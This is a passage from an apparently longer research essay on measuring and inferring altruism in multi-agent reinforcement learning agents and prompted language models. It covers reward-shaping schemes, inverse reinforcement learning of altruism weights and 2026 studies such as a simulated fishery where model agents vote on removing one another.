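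Social value orientation expresses the weights as an angle. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes a version in which the agent receives its own reward plus α(cos φ × own outcome + sin φ × others' average outcome). Even at 45°, the agent's own reward gets more weight because it also counts outside the bracket. With α = 1, its own payoff has a weight of 1.71 and its partner's 0.71, so λ is 0.41, just enough to make helping worthwhile in the example. With α = 0.5, λ is only 0.26 and helping lowers the training reward. McKee and colleagues instead used the angle as a target ratio between an agent's reward and the others' rewards.

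Inequity aversion, which Hughes and colleagues adapted from economics, penalizes an agent by α for each point it is behind its partner and by β for each point it is ahead. Suppose that when one agent helps, it loses 2 points (c) and its partner gains 5 (b). If both agents start with nothing, helping leaves the helper 7 points behind, which always lowers its reward. If the helper starts 10 points ahead, helping narrows the gap by b + c = 7 points and raises the helper's reward when 7β > 2, or β > 2/7. An agent trained this way may always help a poorer partner and never help an equally rich one, so a single helping rate would be a poor summary of its behavior.

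The penalty for being behind can also make it optimal for an agent to give up points to harm another. In the version of Harvest that Mohamed and colleagues used, an agent that fires a beam loses 1 point and its target loses 50. A shooter that is at least 49 points behind narrows the gap by 49, so in a one-step version of the game, firing increases its training reward if α is above 1/49, or about 0.02. Their inequity-averse agents with access to everyone's true rewards almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and ended training with an average group total of −1,935.

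Wei and colleagues combined altruism and fairness in one formula:

(a × ownᵖ + (1 − a) × otherᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is an ordinary weighted average. Lower values of p favour equal outcomes more strongly. The formula uses expected future returns instead of immediate rewards, because agents in these games rarely earn points on the same step.

### Gifts and wider options

Kong and colleagues proposed LASE, a method in which agents give part of their reward to partners that help them. Each agent estimates how much reward it can expect given what everyone just did. For each partner, it then estimates what it could have expected on average if that partner had chosen differently. To do this, it guesses what the partner can see and how it is likely to act. The more the partner's actual choice improved on that average, the larger the share of its current reward the agent gives that partner. Partners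 that made things worse get nothing. Gifts only move reward between agents, so the total stays the same.

Two LASE agents learned to cooperate about 93% of the time in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But an agent gave up only 0.2 points by cooperating and its partner gained 1.2, so putting a weight of 1/7 on the partner's payoff and 6/7 on its own would have been enough to justify cooperating.

The individual results for Cleanup with four LASE agents come from one training run, in which one agent did all the cleaning. It picked no apples but received the most gifts. On the equality scale used earlier, where 1 means equal shares, the LASE group scored 0.80 and a group trained on its total reward scored 0.50. The cleaner in that second group also ended with no apples, but only the LASE cleaner received gifts from the agents it helped, so its cleaning is better described as work done in exchange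 for gifts than as a sacrifice.

The gifts are weak evidence of generosity because a formula, not the agent's policy, sets their size. When Kong and colleagues paired a LASE agent with scripted partners, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always went for apples, as the formula is designed to make it do.

Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded their helper for widening the leader's options. They measured those options in three ways: the number of states the leader could reach within n steps, the entropy of its state after n steps, and the entropy of its next move. Entropy is high when many outcomes are about equally likely. The idea is that more options help with most goals, so the helper doesn't need to know the leader's goal.

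The researchers varied how far ahead the helper looked (1, 3 or 12 steps) and how heavily it discounted later rewards. With a short look-ahead, the helper never learned to hold the door open for the leader when discounting was heavy, and it blocked the leader's corridor when discounting was light. Blocking the corridor raised the helper's training reward even though it kept the leader from the apple, because the apple was in a dead end, where the leader had few places to go.

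Measuring options by the leader's next move has a related problem. A leader that is equally likely to make any of four moves has an entropy of 2 bits. If the leader is next to an apple and 97% certain to step towards it, with the other three moves equally likely, its entropy is only about 0.24 bits. A helper could therefore score higher by keeping the leader undecided. The measure still worked well in the foraging game, although the helper had nothing of its own to lose there. It averaged 55% of its maximum when the leader had a cooperative partner and 19% when it had a random one, and helpers trained on it did about as well as helpers trained on the leader's own reward.

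### Fairness and self-reference in 2026

The 2026 work still rewards agents for others' outcomes, but it changes what the agents need to know and examines more closely who loses out when agents help.

Weighted sums and inequality penalties usually require access to every agent's reward. Mohamed and colleagues removed this requirement by having each agent learn to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then use the same predictor to estimate other agents' rewards from what they see and do.

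In Escape Room, an agent loses 1 point for pulling a lever, and if at least three of the five agents pull it on the same step, everyone standing at the door gains 10. The group's best possible total is 17. Agents trained on their own reward never learned to pull the lever, while two of the self-referenced designs reached 17.

If exactly three agents pull the lever, the self-cost for each on that step is 1 point rather than 11, because the door would stay shut if any of them left the lever. Meeting a weight threshold may not be enough in this game. An agent that pulls alone loses a point and helps nobody, so no weight on others' payoffs makes pulling alone worthwhile.

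In Clean Up, the most productive design gave agents a bonus based on the other agents' true average outcome. The group collected 1,530 apples per episode, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. With inequity aversion based on self-referenced estimates, each agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and got about a fifth of the apples, but the group collected about 12% fewer apples. Both results are averages over eight training runs. Someone who measured each agent in the first group separately would find two agents that help a great deal and at least one free rider, even though all five learned from the same reward formula.

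Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, built fairness into the reward by using logarithms, so that a point matters more to an agent that has little. Each agent maximizes the log of its own payoff plus λ times the sum of the logs of the others' payoffs. For two agents, this is equivalent to Wei and colleagues' formula as p approaches zero. When T is greater than R, mutual cooperation is stable if:

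λ ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S)

Logarithms require positive payoffs, so each agent in the running example now starts with 10 points. This gives R = 13, S = 8 and T = 15. The threshold is then 0.29, compared with 0.4 for a plain sum. It is lower because an agent that doesn't return help raises its own payoff from 13 to 15 but lowers its partner's from 13 to 8.

This calculation assumes that the partner helps. If it doesn't, helping takes the agents from 10 points each to 8 and 15, and the threshold is log(10/8)/log(15/10), or about 0.55. An agent with λ = 0.4 therefore does better by matching its partner's choice. Mutual help and mutual refusal are both stable, and agents could learn either.

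Xu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward in Cleanup with seven agents, giving full weight to others in both cases. With a plain sum, only two agents learned to pick apples, and the group collected about 40 per episode. With logarithms, all seven picked similar amounts, and the group collected about 120. When they varied λ, the weight given to others, in their main version of the logarithmic method, 0.7 gave the best results and full weight the worst. Their episodes lasted only 100 steps, and they acknowledge that apples grew too fast for seven agents to put much pressure on the supply, so the comparison may come out differently when apples are scarce.

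They attribute the plain sum's poor result to a weak link between an agent's actions and its reward, because an agent is rewarded for its teammates' apples even when it has done nothing useful.

### One score for every member

The same weak link exists in s³, Jha and colleagues' training method. Eight teams of four attempt each problem, and each team earns a reward for its best member's success, less the token charge. The learning algorithm then calculates an advantage for each team:

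advantage = (team's reward − average reward of the eight teams) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

It applies this advantage to every token, or fragment of text, that any member generated. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

If two of eight teams succeed and earn 0.9 each while the rest earn nothing, the average reward is 0.225 and the standard deviation is about 0.39. The successful teams then have an advantage of +1.73 and the failed ones −0.58. Each agent receives its team's advantage whatever it did, so an agent that sent nonsense in a successful team gets the same +1.73 as a teammate that shared vital information, while an agent that did everything right in a failed team gets −0.58.

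Shared reward can still teach agents to help, because errors in assigning credit tend to cancel out over many problems. If nonsense messages are equally common in successful and failed teams, training encourages them about as often as it discourages them. Useful messages are more common in successful teams, so they become more frequent. Jha and colleagues point out that the training signal gets noisier as teams grow, because each agent accounts for a smaller part of the result.

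Some acts will still become more common because they happened to occur in successful teams. A researcher who sees an agent send many messages after training can't assume that the messages helped anyone. To find out, the researcher needs to measure the benefit to the recipient, for instance by rerunning the episode from the same point without the message.

### What the s³ experiments measure

Jha and colleagues compared team and individual rewards in the number task and the search task, and also tested the effect of removing communication. The search covered 391 rooms, with 27 possible exit locations. The table gives the agents' success rates before and after reinforcement learning, measured on 32 problems they had not seen, with six attempts at each.

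| Task | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Team reward | 1.6% | 93.2% |
| Numbers | Individual reward | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Numbers | Imitating successful teams | 1.6% | 34.9% |
| Search | Team reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Search | Individual reward | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Search | Team reward, no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Search | Four agents trained and working alone | 81.8% | 80.2% |

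The number task gives the clearest evidence that the reward affected cooperation. Early in training, about half the teams included an agent that never sent its number. With the team reward, about 80% of teams eventually settled on each agent sending one message to everyone. With individual rewards, more and more agents waited to read the others' numbers before sending their own.

Jha and colleagues gave both groups the same prompts, so the individually rewarded agents also read that the whole team shared one reward and that there was no bonus for being individually correct. The payoff described in the prompts favoured sharing, but these agents' training reward gave them no reason to share. Over training, their behaviour followed the training reward.

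Communication helped in the search task, but reinforcement learning accounts for little of the benefit. Teams with messages did 19 percentage points better than teams without them at the end of reinforcement learning, but the gap was already 15 points before it began, when the agents had only imitated scripted explorers.

None of these results shows a substantial sacrifice. With the team reward, an agent has no separate payoff to lose. If a teammate submits the right list, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it submits the list too. If the reward had been the sum of individual successes, the agent would have lost a point by giving up its own attempt.

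Even with individual rewards, sharing a number is very cheap. For a message of 100 tokens in a team of four with 8,192 tokens each, the token charge is:

0.25 × 100 / (4 × 8,192) ≈ 0.0008

A teammate that lacks only that number could gain close to 1 from receiving it. The tiny loss of reward from helping may have played little part in the individually rewarded agents' silence, and their silence doesn't show how the team-trained agents would behave if helping meant losing much more reward.

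The individually rewarded searchers may have had more to lose by helping. The search ends when one agent reaches the exit, and only that agent is rewarded, so a message that sends a teammate down the right branch can lose the sender its reward. Jha and colleagues nevertheless see no conflict of interest in this task. A researcher would have to restart searches from just before a report, and compare how often the sender wins with and without sending it, to find out whether reporting was self-costly.

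### Can a rewarded act be altruistic?

Someone could object that an agent whose training reward rises when it helps has given up nothing. By this argument, the agent is no more altruistic than a salesperson who spends an hour helping a customer and earns a commission for it.

The comparison to a salesperson is misleading because a salesperson still expects a commission at the end of the sale. Once researchers freeze an agent's policy, it receives no training reward for anything it does. Past rewards explain how it came to have that policy. A better comparison is an adult who shares food because their parents praised them for it as a child. Most people wouldn't say that the adult is still working for praise.

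The objection also rules out too much, as Sober and Wilson argued about calling evolved altruism "really selfish". Every disposition that reinforcement learning produces has a history of reward, just as animal altruism has a history of selection. Wang and colleagues used simulated natural selection to shape the rewards their agents learned from, so nobody set a weight on other agents' apples by hand. It would be odd if this made their agents' cleaning altruistic while the same cleaning, learned from a weight a designer chose, was not.

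I think this reply justifies calling the behaviour altruistic, at least in the biologists' sense. An agent that gives up its own payoff for another's benefit meets that definition even if training rewarded it for doing so. But the reply doesn't make the behaviour any more informative.

### Testing without the shared reward

A high helping rate in the training game shows that the training worked, but not what the agent learned. It may have learned to respond to other agents' gains, or it may have learned a routine, such as going to the river whenever it looks dirty. If either would lead it to help 95% of the time there, its helping rate in that game is not evidence for one over the other.

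Removing the shared reward could separate them, but switching it off only during a test usually doesn't change how a frozen policy behaves, because the policy can't observe the change.

One alternative is to continue training the agent on its own payoff alone and see how long the helping lasts. Each helpful act now lowers its training reward, so helping should eventually decline. A slow decline is hard to interpret because an agent that helps 99.9% of the time refuses only once in 1,000 opportunities, so it rarely experiences the higher reward from refusing. The researcher needs a comparison, such as an equally firm habit of pressing a button that lowers the agent's reward by the same amount but benefits nobody. If helping lasts no longer than that habit, its persistence is not evidence of concern for the recipient.

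A researcher could also make the reward rule visible to the agent. During training, a light could show whether the agents share their rewards or each keeps its own. The agent would learn what the light means from tasks that don't involve helping, such as choosing between apples for itself and apples for the team. Every helping task in training would use shared rewards. The researcher would then test whether the agent helps when the light shows that each agent keeps its own reward.

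Suppose an agent that responds to others' gains would still help in 80% of these tests, while one that had only learned to collect a shared reward would help in 10%. A single helpful choice would then be eight times as likely to come from the first kind of agent as from the second. The researcher would still need to show that the agent understands the light, and to include trials with no recipient, because an agent that goes to the river out of habit would also keep going there after the rule changed.

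## Can an agent's concern for others be inferred from its behaviour?

Only someone who controls an agent's training can run the test with the light. A researcher who has only recordings of the agent's play can instead use inverse reinforcement learning to search for a reward that would make the observed behaviour a good choice.

An agent's reward is worth recovering because it can be used to predict the agent's behaviour in new situations. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a tax on financial trades. The tax's effect depends partly on what investors want from trading, so it can't be predicted just from how they trade today. Similarly, a researcher who knew how much weight an agent gives to others' payoffs could predict whether it would help a new partner, or help when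 that meant giving up a different amount of its own reward.

An agent's concern for others is hard to infer from its behaviour because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. For example, a constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

### One choice, several explanations

Suppose an agent can press a button that makes it lose 2 points and gives its partner 5. If it always presses, an altruism weight λ above 0.4 would explain why. So would a λ of zero, if the reward function inferred from its choices also assigns more than 2 points to pressing the button, regardless of who benefits.

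How often the agent presses provides more information, but not enough. Researchers often assume that agents choose better options more often without always choosing the best one. If p is the probability of pressing and ℓ is the liking for the button, a standard formula is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β(5λ + ℓ − 2)

A higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 1, an agent that presses 73% of the time must have 5λ + ℓ = 3, and very different agents satisfy this equation:

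| λ | Liking for the button | Presses when the partner gains 5 | Presses when the partner gains nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 73% | 12% |
| 0 | 3 | 73% | 73% |
| −0.2 | 4 | 73% | 88% |

The agent in the bottom row places negative weight on its partner's points, but it places enough value on pressing the button that it presses anyway. Varying only the cost wouldn't distinguish the three agents. If the cost rose to 4 points, for example, all of them would press 27% of the time. Changing what the partner gains does distinguish them, so removing the recipient is a useful control.

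Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, describe the problem more generally. If an agent has two actions and its partner never changes policy, the agent's behaviour provides only one ratio of probabilities, which can't determine two unknowns. They prove that in some games no amount of data from a fixed pair of policies is enough to choose a good strategy against the agent. They therefore choose each new interaction for the information it will provide. Even then, in the hardest games, halving the error takes about four times as many interactions.

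People make judgements like these from very little evidence. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (*Help or Hinder*, 2009) showed 20 adults short videos of a large agent and a small one in a maze with a flower and a tree. In one video, the large agent first passes over both objects, so it could be trying to reach either. It then blocks the small agent's path, which suggests it is hindering. The researchers modelled the large agent's reward as a weight times the small agent's expected reward, minus the cost of the large agent's own movements. A positive weight meant helping and a negative one meant hindering.

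The model's judgements correlated with people's at 0.83, compared with 0.77 for a model that used only visual cues such as distance. This is evidence about how people interpret behaviour, but people can misread an agent too. The viewers also chose from just four goals for the large agent (the flower, the tree, helping and hindering), which is much easier than recovering an unknown reward.

### A model with an altruism weight

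Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, take on this harder problem. They presented the work at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, in 2026. In their model, the researcher knows neither what each agent wants for itself nor how much weight it gives to others. Agent i, in a group of n agents, acts on an effective reward:

effective reward of i = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + λᵢ/(n − 1) × (sum of rₖ(s, aₖ) over the other agents k)

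Here s is the state, aᵢ is agent i's action, and rᵢ is its intrinsic reward, meaning what it seems to pursue for itself. Wang and colleagues used "intrinsic" for an added bonus, but here it covers everything the agent values apart from others' rewards. This means rᵢ may differ from the agent's own payoff in the game. If an agent likes pressing the button, rᵢ includes that, so the agent could give up 2 points of its own payoff by pressing and still have a λ of zero.

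With two agents, λ has the same meaning as before. In larger groups, it weights the average of the others' rewards, so in a group of three, an agent with λ = 1 gives each partner half the weight it gives itself. If every agent has λ = n − 1, they all have the same team reward. If every agent has λ = −1, their effective rewards add up to zero, so the game is pure conflict.

An agent's intrinsic reward depends only on the state and its own action, so a partner cannot increase it directly. The partner can help only by changing the state, for instance by opening a gate to apples that the agent then collects. Villin and Dimitrakakis argue that this restriction loses no generality, because the state can include any interaction between agents.

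Two other assumptions are more restrictive. One is that agents know each other's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who are familiar with each other, and point out that agents would otherwise change their behaviour as they learned what the others wanted. But an agent may be wrong about its partner's rewards. If it gives up apples to clean a river for a partner that has no use for clean water, the model won't treat this as an attempt to help.

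The other assumption is that each agent has a single λ, whoever its partners are. This makes it possible to combine evidence from different groups, but it rules out agents that favour some partners over others.

### Why one group is not enough

Suppose for now that the researcher knows every agent's λ and wants to find their intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, in which each agent tends to choose actions with higher returns, given that the others do the same. The probability that agent i takes action a in state s is then proportional to:

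exp(βQᵢ(s, a))

Qᵢ is the agent's expected return, measured in its effective reward plus a small bonus for varied behaviour. If the researcher knows β, they can calculate the difference between two actions' returns from the ratio of the actions' probabilities, but the ratio doesn't show which step the reward comes from.

For example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 walks to an open door and eats an apple there on the next step. One explanation is that the apple is worth 1 point to the agent. Another is that the walk is worth 0.9 points, the apple is worth nothing, and turning away from the open door loses 1 point. Under both explanations, the whole trip is worth 0.9 points at the start and eating the apple is 1 point better than turning away, so the agent behaves the same way.

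In general, a researcher can pick any number φ(s) for each state and add the following to the agent's reward without changing the behaviour it predicts:

γ × (expected φ of the next state) − φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. It leaves one free number per state, even with unlimited recordings of the group and a known λ.

Observing the agent with a different partner can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the new partner shuts the door half the time, just as the agent arrives. The trip is now worth 0.45 to an agent that values the apple, but still 0.9 to one that values the walk. If the agent goes to the door less often, the apple is the better explanation. Researchers already knew that watching a single agent in different environments could reveal more about its reward. Villin and Dimitrakakis apply this idea by varying the agent's partners, which are part of its environment.

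### What the rank condition requires

Two groups help only if the partners' behaviour differs enough. Let Tₐ be the table of probabilities for moving from each state to every other state when the agent takes action a and its partners in the first group follow their policies. Let Tₐ′ be the same table for the second group. A change to the agent's reward goes unnoticed only if it is a potential shaping in both groups at once, with numbers φ in the first and φ′ in the second:

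(I − γTₐ)φ = (I − γTₐ′)φ′ for every action a

I is the identity matrix, which leaves φ unchanged. With |S| states, these equations have 2|S| unknowns. The condition is that the system has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that 2|S| − 1 of its equations are independent. The one remaining degree of freedom corresponds to adding the same constant to every reward.

In a game with 512 states, the rank would have to be 1,023. If the partners in both groups act identically, the second group's equations are redundant and the rank is only 512.

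Meeting the condition is enough to recover an agent's intrinsic reward up to a constant if λ = 0, but for any other agent, uncertainty about its partners' rewards also makes its own reward uncertain. Observing every agent in two groups that meet the condition solves this problem and requires only one more agent than the number of players in the game. In a two-player game, three agents can form the pairs 1–2, 2–3 and 1–3, so each agent is in two pairs.

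Villin and Dimitrakakis then prove that the same observations also determine λ when the researcher doesn't know it. Suppose the researcher doubles the estimate of agent 1's λ and tries to keep its predicted behaviour the same. There are three ways to compensate:

- Changing the values of states won't work, because the rank condition allows only a constant shift, while the effect of λ varies from state to state.
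- Changing agent 1's intrinsic reward won't work in both groups, because the partners behave differently in each.
- Halving the partners' rewards would leave agent 1's behaviour unchanged, but the partners' own choices would no longer fit.

The proof assumes that the partners' rewards vary between states. If a partner always gets the same reward, an agent's choices can't reveal how much weight it gives that partner.

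The argument about halving the partners' rewards also depends on the agents sharing the same β, as Villin and Dimitrakakis assume for simplicity. Behaviour reveals rewards only in combination with β, so an agent with small rewards looks like one that chooses less consistently. If a selfish partner's true β is half the assumed value, its rewards will look half as large as they are, and the λ of an agent that helps it will look twice as large. Economists face the same problem when they compare how much two people value something.

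Some games can't meet the condition. Rolland and colleagues show that if a variable changes on its own, as the weather does, the reward can't be fully recovered, however many agents are observed. A clock that runs regardless of what the agents do is another such variable, but the ambiguity it leaves may be harmless, since no agent can control the time. The leftover constant is also harmless in most games, but it can matter where agents can leave early, because it affects whether staying is worthwhile.

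The rank condition may be little help when recordings are finite, as real ones are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, construct a case in which the condition holds but the reverse of the true reward fits almost as well. The agent's actions barely affect what happens next, so its choices are nearly random under either reward. In a new environment where actions matter, the reversed reward performs very badly. By the same reasoning, an agent that can hardly affect its partner would behave almost identically with λ = 1 and λ = −1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour propose measuring how different two environments are, rather than only checking whether they meet the condition.

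When more than one reward fits the evidence, a researcher can report all of them. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) does this for competitive games that fail a rank condition. For the agent with the button, if ℓ could be anything from 0 to 3, the researcher would report that λ lies between 0 and 0.6.

### Two ways to estimate λ

Villin and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that the rank condition is hard to check in practice, so their two Bayesian methods estimate probabilities instead. Each starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible rewards and values of λ, and updates it using the recordings. The prior treats every λ between −5 and 5 as equally likely.

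One method, the direct reward posterior, computes the equilibrium that a candidate set of rewards and λs would produce, then calculates how likely the recorded actions would be in that equilibrium. The method is slow because it computes an equilibrium for every candidate, and it assumes that the agents are in equilibrium.

The other, the policy-oriented reward posterior, first estimates which policies could have produced the recordings. It then favours rewards under which those policies are close to optimal. If Δ measures how far a policy is from optimal, a candidate's prior probability is multiplied by:

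exp(−cΔ)

A larger c penalizes departures from optimal behaviour more heavily. Villin and Dimitrakakis tried two versions of Δ. The imitation gap is the most that any agent could gain by switching to its best response. The stability gap compares each agent's action probabilities with those given by the exponential formula above, and takes much less computation.

### Random games

To test the methods, Villin and Dimitrakakis generated games with three players, 512 states and five actions. Four agents played in all four possible groups of three. Each agent had a random λ between −5 and 5 and a random set of actions that earned it 1 point. The methods used 200 recordings of 1,000 steps each, either divided among the groups or all from one group. The table shows the average squared error in λ over ten runs, scaled so that random guessing would score 1.

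| Method | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-oriented, stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Direct | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Policy-oriented, imitation gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| Multi-agent marginal Q-learning | Not tested | 0.855 |
| Multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | Not tested | 3.313 |

The two methods at the bottom are earlier ones, which Villin and Dimitrakakis adapted to include λ but did not extend to several groups. The fairest comparison is therefore between methods applied to one group, where the new methods have a smaller advantage. The stability-gap version still has less than half the error of marginal Q-learning. Using four groups instead of one cuts its error by a factor of about 15, with no more data in total.

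The direct method did well even with one group, although in theory one group leaves the rewards ambiguous. The prior probably made up for some of the missing evidence. When Villin and Dimitrakakis made the prior on intrinsic rewards nearly uniform in a separate test, the estimates of those rewards became no better than random guesses. The direct method took about 6,200 seconds per game, compared with 384 for the stability-gap version, and got worse with more data in four-player games.

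An error of 0.024 is small for a range from −5 to 5. It corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 in λ, if random guessing means drawing λ uniformly from that range. This is accurate enough to tell a strong altruist from an adversary, but not to tell a selfish agent from one with a λ of 0.4, the threshold for helping in the button example.

The test also favoured the model, because Villin and Dimitrakakis generated the recordings from the equilibrium policies their theory describes. These agents hadn't learned through reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how well the methods would work on neural networks that had. Estimates were worse when behaviour was either very random or nearly deterministic. This makes sense, because random behaviour reveals little about an agent's preferences, while constant helping reveals only that λ is high enough for the agent to help.

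### Building a kind partner from the wrong rewards

The second experiment used a small kitchen with 3,420 states, based on the video game Overcooked. Two of three chefs worked at a time, making and delivering soup. One chef was rewarded for delivering, one for cooking and one for both. All three were slightly antisocial or selfish, with λ between −0.25 and 0. Each method had 1,000 recordings, from either one pair of chefs or all three pairs.

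Villin and Dimitrakakis then used the estimated rewards to build an artificial partner for one chef. They chose the partner's altruism weight, from −8 to 8, and compared it with a partner built from the true rewards. The table shows the errors in the estimates, in the partner's behaviour and in how well the chef did with it.

| Method | λ | Intrinsic rewards | Partner's behaviour | Chef's result |
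|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability gap, three pairs | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Stability gap, one pair | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| Marginal Q-learning | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Copying the recorded behaviour | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With marginal Q-learning, increasing the partner's altruism did not improve the chef's results and sometimes made them worse, so a partner designed to be altruistic could act like an adversary.

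A high altruism weight amplifies any error in the method's estimate of what the chef wants. Suppose a spiteful colleague keeps a chef away from the pot, and the method wrongly infers that the chef likes standing in the corner. A partner built to serve that chef will try to keep it in the corner, and will try harder if its altruism weight is higher, so it will do harm even when the weight is set perfectly.

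The stability-gap method with three pairs came close to the ideal partner across the whole range, though it had never seen an altruistic chef. This is good evidence that it had recovered what the chefs wanted, but weaker evidence that it had measured their altruism. If random guessing again covers the range from −5 to 5, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26, slightly more than the whole range of the chefs' true weights. Guessing zero for every chef would have given a smaller error, about 0.0025.

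### What a recovered λ means

If an agent was trained on a known mixture of payoffs, estimating λ may only recover the value the designer set. The estimate is more useful when the researcher doesn't know how the agent was trained.

A recovered λ can also be used to predict the agent's choices. An agent with λ = 0.6 and no liking for the button values its partner's 5 points at 3, so it should usually give up 2 points to help but refuse to give up 4. The natural test is to estimate λ from some groups and predict the agent's choices in a group left out of the estimate. Villin and Dimitrakakis did not report this test. They measured errors in the random games using a group included in the recordings, and their kitchen experiment tested newly built partners.

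Such predictions can fail if an agent's concern for others depends on the circumstances. Suppose an agent has a λ of 0.8 towards partners that have helped it and 0 towards everyone else. Recordings with equal numbers of both might give an estimate near 0.4, which is wrong for both groups. Inequity-averse agents pose a similar problem, because the weight they give a partner changes sign when their reward falls below the partner's.

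A single weight doesn't seem to describe human altruism either. *The motive cocktail in altruistic behaviors* (2024) reports experiments with 157 people in a laboratory and 1,258 online, who could pay to help a victim or punish a wrongdoer. A model with seven motives fitted their choices best. When intervening was expensive, people behaved as if the inequality between the others barely existed. A fixed λ estimated from choices where helping cost little would therefore predict too much help when it cost more.

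Systematic mistakes can make an agent look more or less altruistic than it is. The model allows for occasional errors, but an agent that never notices that pressing loses it 2 points will look as if it accepts the loss for its partner's sake. Conversely, some of Willis and colleagues' agents ate red mushrooms because they had failed to learn that green ones brought rewards later, and a researcher who assumed they were competent might conclude that they disliked sharing. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) allows for imperfect behaviour by combining several flawed agents and keeping every reward function under which each is good enough. However, allowing for more error leaves more possible reward functions.

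Leaving out reciprocity can make a selfish agent look altruistic. *Empathy* (2021) notes that people who give something up to help may get something back, either from the person they helped or from a third party. In the earlier example of a returned favour, an agent lost 2 points by helping but gained 0.7 overall, because its partner was likely to help in return. If the model's state includes who has helped whom, the expected help counts towards the agent's own return and λ can be zero. If the state omits this history, the model includes only the loss of 2 and the partner's gain of 5, so the inferred λ is above 0.4.

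Even a λ that predicts every recorded choice doesn't identify a motive. According to *The bright and dark sides of egoism* (2022), people who help for selfish reasons stop when the reward or their own distress ends. Batson looked for this difference by letting some students leave. The same test could separate two artificial agents, where one might have learned from a reward for its partner's freedom and the other from a penalty for every step on which it could see a trapped partner. If neither can avoid seeing the partner, both will give up some reward to free it, and the same λ could describe them. If there is a wall to stand behind, the second agent may go there instead of freeing its partner.

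## What do tests on prompted language models measure?

A recovered altruism weight is useful for prediction only if it stays the same across situations. A researcher can change a language model's apparent altruism weight by adding a few sentences to the prompt, without changing the network.

Training an agent on its own payoff discourages costly help, but stating a loss in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If a researcher tells a trained language model "You lose 2 points, and the other player gains 5", the 2 points can influence its answer only because earlier training taught it how people write and reason about losses and gifts.

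A prompted language model may choose to help for reasons that have little to do with the payoffs. It may be following an instruction to be kind, or writing what a generous character would say. It may also recognise a famous experiment and reproduce the usual result.

### The 2023 token experiments

Of the four models that Johnson and Obradovich tested, only text-davinci-003 usually took the most tokens it could when its choice affected nobody else. They tested every whole-number stake from 10 to 1,000 tokens, and the model took the maximum more often when the stake was larger.

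The altruism task was a dictator game with the same range of stakes. A model answered with the number of tokens to share, or "0" to keep them all. Only seven of text-davinci-003's 4,955 answers were unintelligible, compared with about 63% of text-ada-001's.

Text-davinci-003 typically gave other models between 32% and 36% of the tokens, the experimenter 22% and the charity 24%. Johnson and Obradovich compare this favouritism towards other models to parochialism in people. But the model may have been responding to a difference between the prompts in what would happen to the tokens. The experimenter promised to use tokens shared with another model on that model, to keep the monetary value of tokens shared with the experimenter, and to donate the value of tokens shared with the charity.

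The model's gifts to humans resembled those people made in a review of dictator games with 20,813 participants. This resemblance is weak evidence of a human-like concern for others, because the model's training text probably included accounts of such games. The design also meant that giving zero tokens was always the selfish choice. A useful counterpart would have assigned all the tokens to the recipient and asked the model how many it would take.

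Two studies from 2026 go further by putting models into simulations where a loss carries over into later rounds and by varying the instructions to see how much the models' choices change.

### Voting on who leaves a fishery

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used a version of GovSim, a simulated fishery shared by five language-model agents. Each agent needs 7 fish per round for 12 rounds, and any fish left in the lake double, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 fish per round, more than the 35 the agents need. In the harshest setting, which Rehm calls fatal scarcity, capacity falls to 56 and the lake can supply only 28 fish per round, enough for four agents.

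The agents write laws as short computer programs. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the game. Software tests each law and lists its immediate effects, and then the agents vote. Rehm ran the game with eight models, two from each of four developers: Mistral Large 3 and Small 4, Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model had five runs in each setting. The same model played all five agents in a run, so any agent that gave up its place did so for other copies of the same model.

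Almost all the removal laws selected agents by an impersonal rule, such as who had caught too little. The test showed each bill's author which agents the rule would remove. Under fatal scarcity and without extended reasoning, authors voted for their own bill in 39 of 59 cases (66%) when it would remove only others, and in 14 of 74 cases (19%) when it would also remove the author. With extended reasoning, which lets a model write out its thinking before it answers, the figures were 94% and 39%.

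One bill in the standard version of the harshest setting removed four of the five agents, including its author. It passed by three votes to two, and three of the four agents it removed voted for it. The remaining agent reached the last round, and nobody starved.

An agent's expected loss from voting for its own removal is smaller than its loss from being removed, because its vote may not change the outcome. With five voters, its vote decides the outcome only if the other four are evenly split. If each of those four were equally likely to vote either way, this would happen in 6 of 16 cases, so the expected loss from voting yes would be 37.5% of what the agent loses by being removed.

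### One law, twelve versions of the prompt

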